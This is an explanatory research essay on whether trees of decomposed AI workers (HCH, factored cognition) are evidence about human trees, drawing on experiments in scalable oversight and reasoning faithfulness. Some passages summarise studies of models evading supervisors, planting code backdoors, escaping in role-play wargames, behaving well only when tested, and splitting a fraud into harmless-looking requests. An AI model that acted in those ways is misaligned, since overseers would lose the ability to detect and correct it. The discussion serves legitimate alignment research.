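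Conversely, if the model does at least as well as people in every workspace and monotonicity holds, a failed model tree implies that people would also fail with the same split.

### Where dominance fails

Dominance was plausible for GPT-2, which had trouble imitating even simple human decompositions. But trees of GPT-2 rarely succeeded, so they gave little evidence that trees of people would succeed. Trees of current models succeed much more often, partly because the models know more than any one person, but that knowledge also makes dominance fail at many leaves. Models from the period in between may have suited the argument better for a short time. Stuhlmüller described the earlier models Ought worked with as "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers", and added that this limited what Ought could learn.

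One of Christiano's examples shows how much background knowledge matters. In it, workers who each have one day and have never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. If no worker can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread across many workers, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard. A tree of current models could probably write a decent textbook, but every model in it would already have been trained on calculus and relativity, so the result would provide almost no evidence about whether understanding can be spread out in this way.

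A partial control is to ask the same model each root question in a single call, and count the tree's results only on the questions the model gets wrong that way. The nodes could still use knowledge that people lack, so questions built from new material, such as an invented legal code or an unpublished story, would be better.

Dominance also depends on which people the model is compared with. William Saunders, who worked on these ideas at Ought, described three versions of the worker in HCH:

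- Bob, hired through a crowdsourcing site, sees one question, thinks briefly, and then answers it or asks sub-questions.
- A lookup table takes Bob's place. Alice's team of safety researchers has written down 100 million possible questions, with sub-questions for each and simple code to combine the answers.
- Bob works from a manual. Alice's team has tested it on people like him and checks the quality of his work.

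Saunders argued that Bob's good intentions and human way of thinking are not enough to keep the crowdsourced version safe as it grows, because it might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. He placed more hope in the preparation by Alice's team. A critic objected that this loses part of the appeal of Christiano's approach, since researchers would again have to solve the main problems of reasoning in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that Bob can still notice a typo and answer the intended question, where the table might fail.

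Most published comparisons use people who resemble Bob without the manual. A model that beats hurried crowd workers at a node might not beat people who have trained for months with a well-tested manual. A prompt that developers have repeatedly fixed is a kind of manual, so a fair comparison would prepare the people equally well.

### When a better sub-answer misleads the parent

A small example shows how monotonicity can fail. A parent has to say whether a 12-tonne lorry without a permit may cross a bridge, and asks for the bridge's weight limit. The model at the leaf replies, "10 tonnes." A person at the leaf replies, "10 tonnes, though vehicles of up to 15 tonnes may cross with a permit." Both replies are true, and the person's is more complete, but a hurried parent may see "up to 15 tonnes" and wrongly say yes.

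| Sub-answer | Person as parent | Model as parent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's short reply | No (right) | No (right) |
| The person's careful reply | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |

The person does at least as well as the model in every workspace here, so dominance holds. But only the all-model tree gives the right answer; the all-human tree doesn't.

We could make monotonicity hold by calling a sub-answer "better" only if it leads the parent to a better answer. But then nobody could check dominance by looking at a single node, because the quality of a leaf's answer would depend on everything above it. Testing the premise would mean running the human tree, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

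A parent can also go wrong when a worker reports doubt honestly. Suppose five subclaims are all true and a careful worker is 80% sure of each. A parent who multiplies the figures gets 33% and rejects the claim, but would have correctly accepted it if the worker had answered "yes" five times. If all the doubt came from one shared cause, such as whether a reviewer was being sarcastic, the right combined figure would be close to 80%.

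The problem is probably worse in a tuned tree. If the model answers yes too often at the leaves, a developer may tell parents to discount a yes. If people then replace the model at the leaves and answer yes only when they are sure, the same instruction makes parents reject good answers.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found failures of monotonicity in a real system that wrote captions for photographs. It had three parts:

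1. A detector listed words for what it saw, with a confidence score for each.
2. A language model wrote 500 likely captions from the list, without seeing the photograph.
3. A reranker chose the caption that best matched the photograph.

For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who wasn't there, apparently because the language model rated glasses as more likely on a person than on a teddy bear. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which retells the case, notes that the language model usually handled the detector's mistakes well. It also raises the concern that reliability will be even harder to achieve in systems with many more parts, such as the 18 models in Baidu's self-driving software.

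The researcher John Wentworth has described a way monotonicity can fail that gets worse as a tree grows. A worker deep in HCH might ignore the question and reply with a compelling argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Parents pass upward the arguments they find most convincing, whether or not they are correct, so an answer may reach the root because it spreads easily, even if everyone has good intentions.

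A small tree probably wouldn't show this. If one answer in a million is persuasive enough to spread unchecked, a tree with 1,000 nodes has a 0.1% chance of containing one. A tree with a billion nodes would contain about a thousand, competing with one another as they passed up the tree.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A tree can fail because its workers are weak, the decomposition is bad, or the task is unsuitable. Stuhlmüller recalled that in Ought's early experiments, choosing the right task felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. After a failure, it was hard to know whether the mechanism didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better.

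Nushi and colleagues developed a method that helps with this. They had crowd workers correct the output of one part of the captioning system, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and asked other workers to judge the new caption. They repeated this for each part, using 1,000 photographs.

| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
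| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the activities seems to have done slight harm, although a difference of seven captions in a thousand could be chance. Correcting everything helped a great deal. So monotonicity can fail for a particular photograph and still be reasonable to expect on average, at least for a system with three parts.

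The same method works for a decomposition tree:

| What to replace | With what | What it means if the root answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf answers | Answers that somebody has checked | The leaves lacked knowledge or skill |
| Sub-questions | An expert's split | The decomposition was at fault |
| Combining steps | A skilled person who sees the same sub-answers | The parents combined good material badly |

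Researchers can check the task itself by giving one expert the full material and plenty of time. If the expert fails too, the question may be too hard or unclear for the tree's failure to be informative. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hints that in effect partly replaced the sub-questions, and the resulting improvement suggests that poor splits had caused many of the failures.

Replacing one part at a time can miss faults that mask each other. If a tree has both a bad split and weak leaves, fixing only one may change nothing. Similarly, correcting the reranker alone could not help with the 19.2% of photographs for which most workers found no good caption among the ten candidates. Testing every combination of three replacements takes eight runs per question. The full set of corrections cost Nushi and colleagues only $1,850, but a new split near the top of a deep tree requires redoing everything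 below it.

An experimenter could also test the transfer argument without a full human tree, by taking a model tree that succeeds and replacing the model with people at the leaves only. If the people's answers are at least as good as the model's but the root answer gets worse, monotonicity has failed in that tree.

### Why success and failure count differently

*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a mathematical study of whether factored cognition can solve hard problems. In the comments, a reader put a problem to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher: Christiano's scheme could apparently work even if nobody ever showed that people with limited time could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read.

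Shah agreed. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve such exercises without extra tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either, since it had talked from early on about using automation and stored answers to get larger trees. In his view, Ought chose tasks where a success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where a failure would show that factored cognition can't work.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that HCH can solve very hard problems.

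| Result | Chance of this result if HCH would succeed | Chance if HCH would fail | New estimate for HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small human tree fails | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Small human tree succeeds | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| Tree of strong models succeeds | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Tree of strong models fails | 5% | 10% | 33% |

A small tree of people will probably fail at a very hard task whether or not HCH could do it, so its failure is weak evidence about HCH, while success would be strong evidence. A tree of strong models will often succeed because of what the models already know, so its failure is more informative than its success. Failure is a sign that the way the task was split may be bad even for well-informed workers. Before treating that failure as evidence about people, the experimenter should rule out faults that people might not share, such as answering an ambiguous question without asking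 what it means.

One success shows that some split works for those workers, while one failure shows only that one attempt didn't work. HCH fails only if the person at the top can't find any split that works.

The failure of the Relay experiment gave neither Shah nor Wentworth much reason to change his mind about HCH, because both had expected it. Before anybody had played, Shah predicted that passing one of the puzzles between strangers would make it more than 50 times slower to solve, which would take over 250 hours and 1,500 people. He thought the puzzle would most likely be solved by one person who could do all of it within the ten minutes each player had. Wentworth, who was far more pessimistic about decomposition, had also expected Ought's experiments to fail. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the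 puzzle alone.

### Are companies evidence about HCH?

Wentworth argued in 2022 that we already have plenty of evidence, because companies try to split up intellectual work every day and do it badly. He called this an uncharitable rant and said it did not give his considered view. In one of his examples, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He also thinks most people in bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, so filling HCH with well-meaning people would not remove the usual problems.

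Stuhlmüller replied that a deliberately one-sided post leaves other people to correct its errors and work out a balanced view. Wentworth accepted the criticism but still thought it worth publishing his intuitions quickly so that people could argue about them. Their exchange left the question about HCH open.

Shah answered the substance. He argued that a tree of AI workers differs from a company in several ways:

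- The workers can pursue the task without the private aims that people bring to a job.
- One model works at every node, so the cost of developing an elaborate way of working together doesn't grow with the number of workers.
- After 100 rounds of Christiano's scheme with two sub-questions per agent, the system approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no company can.

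Wentworth accepted the point about cost, but said that if so much depends on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. He was not persuaded by the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

A model-run tree is closer to HCH than Ought's human trees were in the effort needed to train its workers. Training the one person in HCH trains every copy, just as repairing a prompt changes every node that uses it. Ought had to teach each participant separately.

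Model-run trees also help test whether coordination problems come from people's private aims. Another participant in the discussion, Wei Dai, pointed out that economic theories of inefficient organisations depend on people having different interests. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared the same goals. Teams of models offer a cleaner test because they have no careers or departments to protect. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, adding an orchestrator hurt performance on Minecraft planning, partly because of unnecessary hand-overs. This supports Wentworth, since it shows that coordination can hurt performance even without competing interests. But the same design helped a great deal with financial analysis, so his pessimism doesn't apply to every task.

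### Correct answers and good intentions

A tree can answer correctly and still be unsafe. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) imagines good people operating the parts of a computer by hand while it runs a program that uses advanced mathematics none of them understands. They can't tell whether the program is doing good or harm, so their goodness doesn't affect what it does. HCH could have the same problem if its workers follow small steps and nobody sees the whole computation.

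Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argues that a system becomes unsafe because some process in it optimises for the wrong thing, and that workers who avoid such processes can be combined without creating one. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he says the safety of his scheme depends largely on whether HCH is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If it is, it should be able to notice when such a computation is going wrong. Measuring how often a model-run tree answers correctly doesn't test whether HCH is better informed in this way.

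In Yudkowsky's example of a Rubik's Cube program, anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals through the computer's memory. A tree that answers every test question correctly has passed only the first of these checks.

Exact copies of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because their answers would have the same properties as the person's own. Yudkowsky's doubt is about imperfect copies. If a copy were like Christiano except slightly less intelligent, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide anything in the program. But if the only evidence is that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could contain any harmful feature that people can't detect. Christiano's scheme also trains new models on the output of trees made of earlier imperfect copies, so trustworthiness would have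 to survive repeated copying.

Christiano replied that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that he relies instead on informed oversight and reliability. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer with insight into a model's thinking checks its actions for harmful side effects. Reliability means having ways to find the situations in which a model might behave very badly, or to show that it won't. If both work, an imperfect copy may still make many mistakes, but these make it less competent rather than malicious. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if somebody convinced him that either was impossible.

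In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including two from Yudkowsky and one from Christiano, and concluded that all six fail. This conclusion gives some support to trees of imitators. It gives much weaker support to trees of today's assistants, because it is about models trained to imitate people, and developers also trained these assistants with rewards.

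Experiments with model-run trees can still provide some evidence about safety, but that evidence is limited even when no tree produces a harmful answer. After 2,000 such trees, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to similar questions in trees of similar size, and the persuasive arguments Wentworth describes might appear only in trees millions of times larger.

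Some failures probably carry over to people. Suppose an experimenter splits a fraud into harmless-looking pieces, such as writing a polite letter from a bank and listing the details that banks use to confirm a customer's identity. If the models help with every piece because no workspace reveals the purpose, honest people with the same workspaces would probably help too. If the models refuse, their training might have made them suspicious of any request involving bank details, so their refusal is weaker evidence of what people would do. Showing people the same few workspaces would take minutes and at least reveal whether they notice what the models noticed.

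## What today's model-run trees show about trees of future models

Future trees will probably have models at their nodes, regardless of how well people could do the same work. An experiment with today's models may therefore resemble those trees more closely than an experiment with people, because it uses the same kind of worker and can be run at a large scale.

From early on, Ought used human participants as stand-ins for future models. Ought (2022) proposed training on short sub-tasks with human or "human-like" demonstrations, and noted that the system could split tasks itself, because splitting a task is also a sub-task.

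In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) argued more broadly that researchers will eventually need to be good at getting reliable help from models that know more than their supervisors, and should start practising now. If serious problems appear during this practice, researchers can study them while the models are still too weak to do catastrophic harm.

The main reply is that today's models differ too much from future ones. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), techniques for supervising very capable systems are often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" with current ones. If a model can answer a question in one call, using a tree to answer it mostly measures the tree's overhead. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* also argues that the existing experiments, most of them on debate, do not generalise to other ways of supervising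 models.

Two early experiments are now old enough to compare with what later models did.

### GPT-3's arithmetic trees

In a blog post on factored cognition, EleutherAI, a group known for building open language models, gave GPT-3 problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. It compared three ways of answering, with ten worked examples in the prompt each time:

- **Stepwise:** GPT-3 rewrote the expression after each small calculation.
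- **Direct:** GPT-3 gave only the final number.
- **Padded:** GPT-3 gave only the final number, after a run of spaces about as long as the written steps.

The padding tested whether written steps help because of their content or only because longer text gives the model more computation.

| Levels of nesting | Stepwise | Direct | Padded | Badly formed stepwise answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
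| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 46.3% |

GPT-3 gave 4 to 11 times as many right answers when it wrote out the steps. But it wrote all the steps in one text, so this was not yet a decomposition tree.

To test a real tree, EleutherAI defined a chain of functions, each of which called the previous one twice. GPT-3 listed the calls it needed, evaluated each one separately, and combined the results. It got 22.0% right at the first level, 5.7% at the second and 0.9% at the third, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% for direct answers. The tree did much better than a single call but still almost always failed at the third level, because every step had to be right and nothing in the design caught mistakes.

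GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% on word problems with five possible answers, barely better than guessing, even when the prompt contained worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions left the hard part inside a single step, such as realising that distance equals speed multiplied by time.

The advantage of written steps in arithmetic lasted for several generations of models, but the GPT-3 result did not hold for every kind of question. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which reviews over 100 papers and tests 14 models on 20 datasets, found that step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

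The result for padding did not hold for later models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also gained nothing from meaningless filler text, but warned against extrapolating this to larger models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* showed that the warning was right. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems without writing any reasoning, filler as simple as "1 2 3" raised its score from 45% to 51%.

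Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of competition problems right without writing any steps, which matters more for trees than the 6-point gain. GPT-3, by comparison, could directly answer only 15.4% of sums with one level of nesting. Many of the splits GPT-3 needed would now only add unnecessary calls.

### Sub-questions and faithful reasoning

A tree may also make reasoning easier to check, which Ought gave as a reason for using factored cognition with language models. But checking a model's written reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

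In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in a single text. In a second method, it wrote sub-questions and their answers, also in a single text. In factored decomposition, a shallow decomposition tree, the model answered the sub-questions in separate calls, without seeing the original question.

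Researchers could not observe the model's actual reasoning, so they tested it indirectly. In one test, they added a mistake to a step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, it probably doesn't depend on the written steps. In another test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy showed an influence that the reasoning left out.

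| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

When the model answered the sub-questions in one text, it resisted the user's suggestion less well than with ordinary chain of thought. Separate calls helped because the workers answering the sub-questions never saw the suggestion. The remaining 9.2 points presumably came from the top of the tree, where the model could still see the suggestion when it chose the sub-questions and the final answer.

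The test with added mistakes is harder to interpret when applied to a tree. A parent that follows a false sub-answer counts as faithful even though it passes the error upward, while one that repairs the mistake would look less faithful. The 33.6% is therefore encouraging for reading the reasoning but rather worrying if the tree has to correct its own errors.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model on four sets of questions. Some later work agrees with their results but doesn't repeat their experiment. In the Go experiment of Yang and colleagues, the recursive model backed its verdicts with valid searches more often than the model that kept everything in one sequence. A third model, which worked in one sequence but could erase finished work, fell between the two. All three were tiny models trained on exact searches, so these results are weak evidence about general-purpose models.

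Newer training methods may make the problem more important. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding a model only for its final answers can improve its accuracy while making its reasoning inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent. A designer who compared successive models only on accuracy would see steady progress and miss the flaws in their reasoning.

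The 4.2 points of accuracy lost by using separate calls could easily disappear. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them when no useful answer came back. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training a model to decompose questions might improve both accuracy and faithfulness, but were unsure.

### Fitting a trend across models

With results from only one generation of models, we can't tell whether performance is improving or declining. It is better to run the same tree on several models of increasing ability, fit a trend to the results, and predict how the next model will do.

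It is easier to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), than to percentages, which can't go above 100. Suppose a designer tests three models with general ability scores of 1000, 1100 and 1200, and finds that each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78 for the tree and by 3.16 for a single call.

| Ability score | Tree | Single call | Tree's advantage |
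|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 (tested) | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 1100 (tested) | 31% | 14% | 17 points |
| 1200 (tested) | 44% | 34% | 10 points |
| 1300 (predicted) | 58% | 62% | −4 points |
| 1400 (predicted) | 71% | 84% | −13 points |

The tree outperforms a single call in every test the designer runs, but if the trend continues, a single call will overtake it at a score of about 1270. The designer would have missed this by testing only the best available model.

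Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used this kind of method to study how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones. They set up games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. The method has four steps:

1. Play every model as Guard against every model as Houdini, and record how often each Guard wins.
2. Turn the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with separate ratings for the two roles.
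3. Compare each rating with the model's general ability. They used its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.
4. Fit a line that is flat while models are too weak to play, rises steadily, and becomes flat again once they can't play any better.

If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

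Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%. The three-part line fitted well in a simple test game where players take turns counting towards 21 and a perfect strategy exists. The other four games were more like real supervision.

| Game | The Guard's task | As models improve | Estimated success across a 400-point gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
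| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guards improve on most sets of questions, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, so debate's 51.7% is close to no supervision at all, though it seems far better than the other games' results. The trends also differ so much between games that a trend measured on debate can't predict what will happen in a decomposition tree, so designers would have to measure the tree itself.

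The last column assumes the best number of steps in a chain of supervision, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. All the steps must succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Christiano's scheme has a similar structure, because each round trains a new model with help from the previous one.

For example, suppose a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. The aim is to supervise a model whose general ability is 400 points above the first Guard's.

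| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. A longer chain makes each supervisor's job easier but adds chances to fail, the same trade-off as in splitting a question.

These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue without flattening. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so nobody has checked the predictions for whole chains. Data from three or four models on the rising part of the line can't show where it will flatten. The whole comparison also depends on Chatbot Arena scores, which partly reflect which style of answer people like.

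The details of a game can change what a trend means. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often only because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it, so the trend doesn't show growing skill at deception.

### When models no longer need the tree

If designers keep using the same questions, a tree's advantage will eventually shrink because models learn to answer them directly. The smaller advantage would show only that these questions no longer need a tree, not that trees have stopped working.

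The theory of Nadgir and colleagues shows that a shrinking gap can be misleading. In their formula, the errors of direct and stepwise answers both fall in proportion to D^(−1/d), where D is the amount of training data and d is the dimension of the inputs. In the earlier example with d = 4, sixteen times as much data halves both errors.

| Training data | Error of direct answer | Error with four steps | Difference |
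|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 40% | 7.1% | 32.9 points |
| 16 times as much | 20% | 3.5% | 16.5 points |
| 256 times as much | 10% | 1.8% | 8.2 points |

The difference in points keeps halving, although the stepwise answer always has less than a fifth of the direct answer's errors. A designer comparing generations should therefore look at the ratio of errors as well as the difference. In practice, the ratio will change if splitting adds its own mistakes, such as unclear sub-questions, that do not become rarer at the same rate.

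The obvious remedy is to make the questions harder for each generation. This is easy with arithmetic, because a program can add levels of nesting and check the answers. For open-ended questions, Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than experts. They then try to help the less able group reach the experts' judgments without using the experts' knowledge.

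Sandwiching stops working once a model is better than every expert. Cotra suggested that if a technique has worked for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail just beyond the best of them. That seems reasonable for models slightly better than the best people, but much less so for models that are far better.

### When training or motives change

GPT-3 learned only to predict text. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model was also trained on people's preferences, and many newer models learn from rewards for correct final answers. A trend line through all three kinds of model would mix the effects of greater ability with those of different training. A comment on *Thoughts on process based supervision* makes a similar point about safety plans, that simply supervising an AI's proposed plans might work very differently depending on whether its ability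 came from reinforcement learning or from predicting text. Designers can fit a separate trend for each kind of training, but they may then have only two or three models per trend.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They named two ways this setup differs from the real problem.

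The first is pretraining leakage. Today's models were trained on many examples of people doing these tasks well, so a weak supervisor may only need to bring out what the model has already learned. Nobody has written comparable examples of superhuman work. A tree of current models has the same advantage whenever its sub-questions resemble ones that people have answered in print.

The other difference is imitation saliency, or how easily a model can learn to copy its supervisor. A more capable model may be better at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. It could then learn to repeat those mistakes instead of giving the right answer. If so, a more capable student in distillation would reproduce the tree's errors more exactly.

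*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support to the second worry. Its bounds show that the strong model's results depend heavily on the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and that too much training makes the strong model overfit the weak model's answers. More hopefully, the paper also shows that under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree. But if the strong model copies the weak one perfectly, they don't disagree at all, so this result doesn't guarantee any improvement.

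Trends are least reliable if future workers have aims of their own. A model might behave well during testing because it recognises the test, then behave differently in use. Until that happened, results could appear to improve with each generation. Cotra considered this the scariest problem and admitted that her proposal did not tackle it directly, though she expected smaller versions of the problem to appear first, in time for researchers to study them.

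Engels and colleagues told their Houdinis to misbehave, so their results measure how well a model can evade supervision when asked to, not whether it would try unprompted. Estimates for trees would have a further problem, because calculations about voting and error correction usually treat mistakes as accidents. If one model works at every node with the same hidden aim, asking it five times and taking a vote gives little protection.

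### Which findings should last

Findings about information flow should last longest, because they depend on what information a worker receives. If a sub-question contains no trace of the user's suggested answer, that answer can't sway any worker, however capable. The protection is weaker if the wording reveals the suggestion. A worker asked "Why is B correct?" can infer that the parent prefers B, and better models may well detect subtler hints.

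Yang and colleagues' proofs about deep recursion also concern information flow. One proves that a more elaborate program for managing the calls adds no further power, given the same limits on text and depth. A larger context window changes how big a problem has to be before recursion matters, but the proofs still apply. They don't show that recursion helps with reading a long document, because recursion can't make a call's input shorter than the text the call needs to read.

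The earlier arithmetic of error correction and voting should also hold for future models, because it applies to any kind of worker. Designers will have to measure again, for each model, how many errors parents repair and how many mistakes workers share. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that workers may share more mistakes as models improve.

A good split may also depend more on the question than on the worker. When Nadgir and colleagues tested their formula on an image classifier, merging categories into fewer, meaningful groups reduced errors, but merging them at random made little difference. This is only an analogy so far, but if it carries over to language models, dividing a question along arbitrary lines will not help much, even with excellent workers.

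Prompts go out of date much faster. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built their prompts around 14 worked questions and kept adjusting them to fix the failures they saw in one model. Nearly half of GPT-3's answers at the third level of nesting were badly formed, often because of unbalanced brackets. A prompt adjusted to prevent such errors would be of little use to a model that rarely makes them.

Absolute accuracy is also a poor guide, since it depends on the model, the prompt and the difficulty of the questions. Differences between two methods on the same model are more useful, but some will last longer than others. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, answering sub-questions in separate calls was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, but its accuracy fell by 12.1 fewer points when the user suggested a wrong answer. A model that writes clearer sub-questions could close the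 accuracy gap. The advantage against wrong suggestions is more likely to last, at least for models that still give in to them, because it comes from the workers not seeing the suggestion.
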